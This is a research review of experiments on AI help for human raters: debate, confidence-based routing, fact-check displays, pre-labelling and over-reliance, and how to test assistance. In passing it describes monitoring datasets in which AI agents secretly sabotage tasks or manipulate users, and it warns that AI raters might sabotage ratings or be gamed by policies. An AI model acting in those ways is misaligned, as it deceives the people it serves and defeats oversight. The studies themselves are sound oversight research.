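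Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most recent large experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aviation. By design, about half began with a wrong general belief about the topic. In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

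In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources debated the claims, and judges could question them over three rounds.

In an earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories and show the judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Some debaters were people, mostly from a university debate team, and others were copies of GPT-4.

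The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after each kind of help. The judges of the stories had almost no information before they got help, so about 50% of their initial judgements were correct.

| Study | Debaters or adviser | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
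| Michael and colleagues | People | 50% → 74% | 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50% → 80% | 50% → 78% |

The gain of 16 points with Claude Opus 4.5 is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but less certain than it looks. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the lone-adviser group. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and judges who guessed both times would have moved back towards 50%. With groups this small, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or the 48.8% with a lone adviser.

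Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion between judges after a debate did not improve accuracy further. Confident judgements were more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

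### How a lone adviser misleads judges

Rahman and colleagues' results show most clearly what the second debater adds. When a lone adviser argued for the right answer, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, but it fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser argued for the wrong one. This fall is over-reliance, in which people do worse with an AI's help than without it on items where the AI is wrong. Only 49% of initially correct judgements stayed correct after the adviser argued against them.

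The adviser swayed judges about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and because it was wrong half the time, the two effects nearly cancelled. An adviser that was right 70% of the time, and that judges trusted equally, would match the 70.1% that debate achieved. The experiment therefore supports debate over an adviser that is wrong half the time, but not over single advisers in general.

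Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate with debate than with the lone adviser, but for sceptical judges the difference was under 5 points and could be due to chance.

The effect of a lone adviser depends on how well it can argue for a falsehood. In the story experiment, people assigned the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). This helps explain why debate had no advantage with GPT-4. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger lone advisers and became less accurate as a result. Even if raters can safely handle one model's critiques, they may therefore be misled by its successor's.

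Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 52% of the mistaken judgements with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater hadn't used the available evidence well, which happened in 46% of the mistaken judgements. In 25%, possibly including some of the same debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A rule requiring a second round would prevent this.

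### When debate is worth its cost

Debate sessions in the COVID-19 experiment averaged about 11 minutes, while Christiano's contractors compared two robot clips in seconds. If errors are random, raising accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% makes each label about 2.3 times as informative. Collecting more unaided judgements would then be a better use of raters' time if each took less than about five minutes. Debate makes more sense for systematic errors, which extra labels can't remove.

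The benefit of debate also seems to depend on the debaters having information or skill that the judge lacks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker language models as judges, found that without this difference in access, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer. Elasky and colleagues (2026) later found that debate helps only when the debaters can classify answers better than the judge.

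The experiments with people fit this pattern. Michael's judges could not read the story, Rahman's had not seen the sources, and Carro's lacked specialist knowledge, although nobody hid a text from them. In each case a debater could bring up facts the judge didn't have. If the judge already has all the facts and can assess them as well as the debaters can, debate mostly adds persuasion, and half of that persuasion supports the wrong side.

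Results don't carry over between AI judges and people. Carro and colleagues also tested language models as judges, without giving them any particular belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance. This matters for projects such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to assign training rewards rather than mainly to help people.

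Debate is therefore most promising for collecting preference labels when raters can't examine everything that matters, as with long documents or large programs. Debaters can reveal little about two short chatbot replies that differ only in tone. They also need access to the evidence that the rater is missing. In the earlier example of an assistant that hides error messages, two debaters who saw only the clean log would know no more than the rater about whether the installation had worked.

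## Showing raters AI evidence, answers or verdicts

Critiques and debates give raters arguments to weigh. An AI can also do more of the raters' work by looking up facts, proposing an answer or giving a verdict. If its verdicts are accurate enough, people don't need to judge every item. The developer then has to decide which items people should still judge and how much of the AI's work to show them.

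### Sending people what the AI is unsure of

Routing means deciding item by item whether the label comes from a person or from an AI, usually by the AI's confidence. Suppose an AI compares the two summaries of the annual report 50 times and prefers summary A 48 times. Its confidence is 96%, so the developer accepts its label. If it prefers A only 28 times, the pair goes to a rater. The accuracy of the combined labels is

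accuracy with routing = AI's accuracy on all items + s × (h − a)

Here s is the share of items that go to people, h is people's accuracy on those items, and a is the AI's accuracy on them. People can be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the labels if they are more accurate on the items they receive.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested routing on fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

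The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded the badly formatted runs. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. This confidence was fairly well calibrated, so the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was higher.

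A total of 475 crowd workers then judged the same sentences without any help from the AI.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Single raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| Routing | 89.3% |

Routing gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Since 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, the formula gives 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 89.3%. The improvement over the AI alone is small but statistically significant (p = 0.012).

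Routing also saves money, which can be spent on more votes per sentence. If people judge only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, the same total number of human judgements gives each of the 280 nearly seven times as many votes.

The weakness of routing is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, including about 125 that it kept. Even flawless raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. In preference training, these mistakes would go straight into the reward model's training data. If many of them favoured the same feature, such as a confident tone, they would add a systematic error that even careful raters could not remove.

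Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the measured accuracy a little. The exact threshold did not matter much, though, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

### Ten versions of the rater's screen

The AI's fact-check can also help the people who receive the difficult sentences, even though the AI is less accurate than they are on those sentences. To find out which parts of it help, Jain and colleagues recruited again from the same pool of crowd workers and divided them into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. They spread those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across the groups. One group worked without assistance. The other nine saw different combinations of the following:

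- **Search results:** the AI's queries, with links and short extracts.
- **Evidence:** the quotations that the AI had selected, word for word, with links. Raters who saw these also saw the search results.
- **Reasoning:** the separate claims in the sentence, with an explanation of how the evidence bore on each.
- **Verdict:** the AI's label for the sentence.
- **Confidence:** a percentage, with the word "low", "medium" or "high".

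One of the nine groups saw a simple form of debate, with one complete fact-check for the sentence's accuracy and another against it.

The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from unaided raters.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
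|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Higher (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Higher (86%) | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Higher (84%) | Lower |
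| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Displays that combined reasoning with a verdict helped raters most where the AI was right and harmed them most where it was wrong. Raters shown evidence, reasoning and a verdict clearly over-relied on the AI, and their accuracy on its mistakes fell to about 45%, an estimate based on the group's overall result. The AI was right on only 60% of the sentences, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

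Evidence alone raised overall accuracy to 73.3% (p = 0.023), and no other display produced a significant gain. This is probably because the AI can find the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it finds the right line in an annual report but reads last year's column instead of this year's. A rater who sees only the quotation may check the column heading, but has less reason to if the quotation appears under the verdict "accurate".

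The case for showing raters only evidence is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. They describe it as the only display that helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. But reasoning without a verdict and a verdict alone also helped when the AI was right, and neither did statistically significant harm when it was wrong. Accuracy still fell with both, and at least one of the drops only just missed the usual threshold for significance. The overall gain from evidence would also no longer be significant after a standard correction for comparing nine displays with the same control group.

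Debate had no clear effect. Raters who saw it had twice as much text to read as those with the next longest display, and some may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for both sides. The debate was a single exchange of prepared cases, so the result provides little evidence about debates in which each side can answer the other.

Under-reliance, in which raters are wrong when the AI is right, persisted in every group. Even with the most helpful display, raters misjudged 14% of the sentences that the AI had labelled correctly.

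Warnings and money did little to prevent over-reliance. Everyone who saw AI output had read that it could be misleading. In a separate test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy. With this bonus on offer, unaided raters were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. Raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters. Every display also made raters slower.

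### Raters with more practice

The most accurate method in the study combined routing with raters who saw the evidence. To collect enough votes per sentence, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 participants. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes were right 84.5% of the time. Using these majority votes instead of the earlier ones from unaided raters raised the accuracy of routing from 89.3% to 91.3%.

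These two figures come from different raters, though. The unaided raters judged the sentences in the first wave of the study, while the evidence condition was open to anyone from the earlier waves, including people who had already practised the task.

A third wave allowed a fairer comparison, because all its groups worked at the same time and came from the same experienced pool. Individual unaided raters were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Routing was 90.3% accurate with their majority votes and 90.5% accurate with evidence-assisted majorities. Evidence thus added 0.2 percentage points instead of the original 2, and much of the original gain may have come from practice.

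More assistance made single raters less accurate on the low-confidence sentences. Those who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters (p = 0.004).

The evidence may still have helped indirectly. Participants could take part in more than one condition, so some unaided raters may already have seen which sources the AI searched and which quotations it picked. If that taught them how to check facts, part of the benefit would appear in the control group. The experiment can't separate this effect from ordinary practice. Either way, a developer can't assume that a display that helps raters at first will still help them after more practice.

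### Routing across nine kinds of task

Fact-checking suits routing unusually well, because the AI's confidence helped indicate whether it was right, and people did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure of. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 1,886 items from nine datasets, which included factual questions, long stories, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times and reported its confidence each time. About 420 people answered without assistance.

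The researchers dropped one dataset because the AI was already right on 98% of it. They set the routing thresholds on 40% of the remaining items and measured the results on the other 952, a stricter test than Google DeepMind's. On those 952 items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, the majority of raters 49.9%, and the best routing rules 69.3%.

That gain of 0.4 points amounts to four more correct answers, three of them on questions from the FACTS Search dataset. It is far too small to distinguish from random variation, and the researchers calculate that a study of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting a true effect that small.

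Perfect routing would have raised accuracy further, to about 78%, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items. There seem to be two reasons why routing by confidence caught so few of these items.

The items on which the AI had low confidence were often hard for people too. Xu and colleagues examined the 10% of each dataset on which the AI was least confident (20% for the reasoning puzzles). On the 122 of these items kept for testing, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 35.2% of the time. This makes h − a negative in the formula above, so sending all of these items to people would have made the labels worse. Even if the AI's confidence predicts its own accuracy well, it can therefore be a poor guide to where people would do better.

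On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence didn't even predict its own accuracy. The researchers tried 19 ways of calculating confidence, and none separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. Recalibration couldn't help, because it only rescales confidence scores and these contained no useful signal. On SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high.

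Routing items to people or the AI by content might work better than routing them by confidence. On FACTS Search, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one fact, such as the oldest film produced by a particular actress. The AI did better on questions that chained several facts together. In a set of transcripts called Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address. The AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, so the patterns need testing on new items.

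Disagreement alone is weak evidence that people have something to add. The researchers see great potential in SHADE-Arena because people and the AI gave different answers on 60% of the transcripts. The question was whether the behaviour was suspicious, yes or no, so whenever they disagreed, one of them was right. But random guesses would also have differed from the AI's answers on about half of the transcripts, and many of those guesses would have been right. The people in this test were right on only 42% of the transcripts.

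### Two candidate answers, or a question in parts

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence items. In the first, 46 participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

About two thirds of that gain came from items the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers call this pattern over-reliance, but it does not meet Jain and colleagues' stricter definition, because accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong. However, participants adopted an AI suggestion in 61% of those cases, and they tended to settle on the first candidate even when the second was correct.

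The candidate answers helped most when they made checking easier, for example by letting a reader search a long story for one particular event. They did harm on tedious questions that a careful person could have solved alone, because people could accept a plausible wrong answer instead of working through the question.

Majority voting raised unaided raters from 28.4% to 35.2%, but assisted raters only from 38.3% to 38.5%. The small gain is consistent with assisted raters copying the same wrong suggestions. Voting therefore shrinks the benefit of the two candidates from about 10 points to 3. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, raters who saw only evidence gained more than nine points from voting, although they also had more votes per item.

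The second method split each question into about nine subtasks. GPT-5-mini answered those where its confidence was at least 80% and left the rest, about a fifth, to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The table compares majority answers on the low-confidence items.

| Task | Items | Unaided | Two candidates | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual search (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% | 30% |
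| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 38% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 28% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50% | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Deception (three datasets) | 17 | 53% | 76% | 0% | 82% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 39% | 30% | 38% |

Most rows are based on so few items that one or two answers noticeably change the percentage, but the largest differences have plausible explanations. A factual question that links several facts is easy to split into separate searches, and people could complete the searches on which the AI had low confidence. On the stories, the AI did almost every subtask itself, so human judgement contributed little to the improvement.

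On the deception transcripts, the subtasks left out the question they were meant to help answer. In one conversation, an AI gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so neither the AI nor the rater considered it. The researchers suggest telling the model to create subtasks about the assistant's behaviour instead of the topic, but they have not tested this.

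These mixed results fit the broader pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, teams of people and AI often did worse than one of the two alone. Teams were more likely to gain when people were better than the AI, or when the AI did only part of the task. Routing in the fact-checking study met the first condition by giving people only the sentences on which they were stronger. The subtasks met the second condition but still failed on two kinds of task, so dividing the work helps only if the answers to the parts together answer the original question.

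### Who corrects a wrong suggestion

Many labelling projects go further than showing candidate answers and fill in a label for a person to confirm or change. This practice, called pre-labelling or pre-annotation, is meant to save time, but it relies on people noticing when the label is wrong.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 participants. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a suggested figure for a particular year and type of emission, attributed to an AI, and participants were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that a real language model had made on such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

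The kind of mistake mattered a great deal:

- **Altered digits:** participants caught 82% of figures that did not match the table.
- **Wrong cell:** they caught about 77% of figures that belonged to a different year or type of emission.
- **Broken rule:** they caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the right place but did not meet the definition in the instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout.

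People like these, checking an AI's pre-labels, would therefore correct most of its typing errors but miss most of its conceptual ones. Whatever mix of mistakes the AI starts with, those that reach the training data tend to be misunderstandings of the rules, which are likely to skew labels in the same direction each time.

Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 of them had answered six questions on AI and automation in a survey a week or more earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Participants who had not taken the survey, and who resemble an ordinary crowd of annotators, performed much like those with favourable views.

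This doesn't mean developers should hire sceptics. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so suspicion helped. If only one in twenty had been wrong, the sceptics' false alarms could easily have outweighed the errors they caught. Sceptical people may also differ in other ways that make them better at reading tables, since these attitudes weren't assigned at random.

Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong, presumably because doing so took more effort. As a result, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors. With an AI that makes a different share of mistakes,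 the extra work could raise or lower accuracy. A developer can avoid this bias toward accepting suggestions by requiring the same amount of work to accept one as to reject it.

The other two features had no clear effect. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, and neither did the bonus in the fact-checking study. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Obvious early mistakes therefore did not make participants more cautious, which suggests that showing raters a few AI failures during training may not prevent over-reliance.

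The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows which errors people miss and who misses them, but not how many errors they would have made by themselves. A participant who accepted a figure that broke the rules may have trusted the AI too much, or may not have understood the rules.

### Labels that move towards the AI's

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include a group that saw no AI suggestions. Its 410 crowd workers tagged quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston with themes from a fixed list. In the main experiment, the quotations came from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, and the list had 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people tagged each of 200 quotations, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups also saw tags suggested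 by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81 to 87%, depending on the format. All five annotators agreed with a suggested tag 8% of the time without assistance and 38% of the time when the form highlighted it in advance.

GPT-4 scored much higher against these labels. The researchers used F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and unwanted tags and equals 1 when every tag matches. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's tags were the same in both comparisons, so the increases came only from the change in labels.

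The conclusions a reader would draw from the discussions also changed. Unaided annotators found only four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest of the personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, making it tied for second most common.

The experiment had no independent correct labels to compare against, so the assisted labels may not be worse. Unaided annotators often disagreed, and GPT-4 may have reminded assisted annotators of themes they had overlooked. The assisted annotators said they understood the task better, and they failed the researchers' comprehension checks no more often than unaided annotators. But their labels can no longer serve as an independent check on GPT-4.

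Agreement between raters also becomes a misleading sign of accuracy, because showing them the same suggestion raises agreement whether or not the suggestion is right. In preference training, the risk is greatest when the same model writes the outputs and suggests the labels, because the model is then trained on its own preferences as if they were human feedback.

Suggestions did not save time in this experiment either. Annotators in the main experiment spent about 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Part of the increase may be because assisted annotators also answered a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

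### Replacing raters altogether

The most extreme form of routing sends nothing to people and trains on the AI's labels alone. By average accuracy, this would beat using only people in both routing studies. The AI was right on 87.7% of the fact-checking sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority of raters, and on 68.9% of the varied items, compared with 49.9%. Newer models would probably lead by more. However, the raters in both studies were crowd workers, and experts might have done considerably better on the science questions.

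Average accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. In each study, the AI's label was the most common answer from many runs, which removed most of the random variation. The remaining errors were ones the model makes more often than not, so asking it again wouldn't correct them. Unlike a varied group of people, a single AI rater applies the same biases to every label in the dataset, and a policy can learn to exploit those biases during optimisation.

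In the deception transcripts, for example, an AI judge that catches suspicious links but misses social manipulation would penalise a policy only for the links. Its overall accuracy on Hidden Agenda was 82%, about the same as people's, which does not reveal this gap. A developer who used the judge's confidence to decide which transcripts to send to a person would not have sent the ones with social manipulation.

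Using a second AI as a check is only a partial safeguard, because different models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's tags scored 0.62 for agreement with GPT-4's, while neither model scored above 0.47 for agreement with unaided people. A developer who used one model to check the other would have overestimated how well either matched human judgement.

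Human judgement is also the standard of correctness for many preference labels. An AI can in principle check a profit figure better than any rater. But if the question is which of two accurate summaries people would find more useful, a label that contradicts their preference is wrong by definition, no matter how capable the model that produced it is. Jain and colleagues argue on these grounds that people will still have to provide some of the feedback even if AI raters overtake them on factual tasks. They add that an AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, which is another reason not to rely on its labels alone.

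Neither routing study collected preference labels, so it isn't known how well an AI's confidence would identify the pairs on which people's preferences differ from the AI's. A model could easily be confident about a matter of taste. For example, it might choose the longer of two summaries in all 50 runs because it favours length. Routing by confidence would then keep that pair from people who might have preferred the shorter one.

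## Checking that assistance improved the labels and the policy

An assistant that helps one group of raters on one task may not help another group, or may mislead them. A team therefore has to test the assistant on its own task rather than rely on published results to decide what its raters should see. The team first checks the labels, then a policy trained on them.

### Testing the labels

The basic test is an experiment in which the team randomly assigns raters to work with or without the assistant, and both groups judge the same pairs during the same weeks. A before-and-after comparison would mix the assistant's effect with that of practice, which raised unaided accuracy by more than seven points during the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Letting raters choose whether to use the assistant could also bias the comparison, because those who choose it may be more careful or more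 trusting than the rest.

Two controls from that study are worth copying. The researchers counted only each participant's first 42 judgements when comparing displays, so that fast raters would not dominate the results. When they compared majority votes, they limited both conditions to the same number of votes per sentence, because extra votes improve a majority whatever the raters see.

To measure accuracy, the team also needs trusted labels, ideally from experts who have never seen the assistant's output. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project that built open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that people working without AI tools matched the trusted labels on 81% of objective pairs, while a combination of AI and human labelling matched on 87%. But the people who made the trusted labels had been free to consult AI assistants, so some of the unaided raters' apparent mistakes could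 be errors that the assistants introduced into the trusted labels.

The team then splits the results by whether the AI's verdict was right. A right verdict can still come with bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. It reports that 20 to 30% of the judges' correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and 44% did for one small model. An AI scored the critiques by their similarity to the human ones, so a sound objection that the person had missed could count as a flaw. The researchers validated this scoring on only 49 examples.

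If raters see the AI's reasoning, the team should have experts check some of it too. Suppose the AI prefers the right summary but wrongly objects to a correct sentence in the other. A careful rater who checks the objection may reject the verdict, which would be counted as under-reliance, while a careless rater who accepts the verdict would be counted as correct.

Matters of taste have no right verdict to sort by. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI feedback as biased wherever the AI's probability of preferring an output differs from people's, and a team can apply the same idea to assisted raters. Suppose 60% of unaided raters prefer the shorter of two accurate summaries, but only 45% of assisted raters do. If raters were assigned to the two groups at random, the team can conclude that the assistant caused the shift, but not that the shift is an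 improvement.

Finally, the team repeats the test once raters have had practice, because showing evidence gave the experienced fact-checkers almost no benefit. Permanently keeping a small group of raters unaided would make this easier, and would also let the team measure the effect of the developer's updates to the assistant.

### How many judgements the test needs

The team needs about 1,100 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% at the usual significance level. Judgements from the same person tend to be similar, so the real number is higher.

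Harm from AI assistance is harder to measure when the AI is usually right. If it is right on 90% of pairs, only one judgement in ten is on a pair where it could mislead the rater. Detecting a drop in rater accuracy from 60% to 35% on those pairs takes about 60 judgements of them per group, or 600 per group across all pairs. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 per group, or 15,000 across all pairs. A modest test can rule out severe over-reliance but not mild over-reliance.

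Adding more pairs with wrong verdicts would shorten the test, but raters who see many obvious mistakes may become more suspicious than in normal work. It is safer to keep the usual mix and run the test for longer.

### The break-even point

Suppose the AI is right on a share a of the pairs. Assistance raises raters' accuracy by h points on those pairs and lowers it by d points on the others. Then

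net effect = a × h − (1 − a) × d

and the net effect is zero when

a = d / (h + d)

With invented figures of h = 12 and d = 25, assistance adds 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 25 = 8.3 points if the AI is right on 90% of pairs. If the AI is right on 60%, assistance subtracts 2.8 points. It breaks even when the AI is right on 25/37 of pairs, or about 68%.

Three of the studies described earlier give enough detail to fill in real values:

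| Study and display | AI right | Change where the AI was right | Change where it was wrong | Net effect | Break-even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jain and colleagues, evidence | 60.5% | +8.0 | +2.5 | +5.8 | None |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 60.5% | +14.7 | about −16.5 | +2.4 | 53% |
| Rahman and colleagues, lone adviser | 50% | +22 | −24 | −1 | 52% |
| Xu and colleagues, two candidate answers | 37.7% | +17.4 | +5.3 | +9.9 | None |

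Where assistance helps both on items the AI got right and on items it got wrong, it helps overall at any level of AI accuracy. But neither of the small gains on items the AI got wrong was statistically significant, so the true effect on those items could be negative.

The assistant's accuracy, a, must be measured on the pairs that raters will judge. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of those routed to people. With the invented figures for h and d, the same display would raise accuracy by 7.4 points if raters saw every sentence, but lower it by 2.6 points on the sentences they received. A team that tests its assistant on a random sample and then introduces routing could therefore end up with assistance that lowers accuracy.

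The other two values can also change. Raters who are already right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. The formula also counts every wrong label equally, although a wrong label on a near-tie does little harm. A team can allow for this by weighting each pair by how strongly the experts preferred one output.

### Mistakes that raters copy

Assistance can make each rater more accurate without making their majority vote more accurate. If three unaided raters each err independently on 25% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on 15.6%. Suppose assistance cuts each rater's error rate to 20%, but on 15% of pairs all three copy the same mistake from the AI. The majority is always wrong on those pairs. On the other 85%, each rater errs independently about 6% of the time, which adds less than one percentage point to the majority's error rate and brings it to 15.8%, slightly worse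 than without assistance.

With more raters, the comparison becomes much less favourable to the assistant:

| Raters per pair | Majority error, unaided | Majority error, assisted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 15.0% |

Agreement between raters would also wrongly suggest that assistance improved the labels here, since two assisted raters agree on 91% of pairs and two unaided raters agree on only 62.5%.

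A better check is to count how often two raters both choose the wrong output. If assisted raters erred independently, this would happen on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs, but here it happens on 15%. An excess is normal because some pairs are hard for everyone, so the team should compare the assisted group's excess with the unaided group's.

Mixing assisted and unaided raters can help. If one assisted rater and two unaided ones judge each pair, the majority is wrong on just under 14% of pairs, a lower error rate than with three raters of either kind. This assumes that unaided raters err on 25% of the pairs where the assistant misleads people, the same rate as on other pairs. If they err on half of those pairs, the advantage disappears.

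Mistakes that raters copy from an assistant are also systematic, so training can magnify them, whereas it would average out the same number of random mistakes. The risk is greater when the assistant resembles the policy. For example, if the policy takes last year's profit from the wrong column of an annual report, an assistant built on the same model may make the same mistake and endorse the figure. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, though they did not measure how often this happens.

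Shared blind spots would also make the assistant less accurate as training proceeds, because outputs it wrongly judges to be good would get high scores and become more common. If the share of pairs it judges correctly fell from 90% to 65%, the display in the invented example would go from adding 8.3 points to subtracting about one. The team should therefore repeat the test on outputs from the trained policy.

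### Book summaries

In the earliest well-known attempt to train a policy on assisted labels, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which averaged over 100,000 words. The model could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. When raters compared two higher-level summaries, they read the model's lower-level summaries instead of the book.

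The researchers tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 in over 5% of cases and a 5 in over 15%, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. With the largest model, reinforcement learning on raters' comparisons produced better summaries than training the model to imitate human-written ones.

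The experiment had no control group of unaided raters. Labels from raters who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much each. The results show that a policy can improve with labels from raters who depend on a model's output, but not how much better or worse it would have done with labels from unaided raters.

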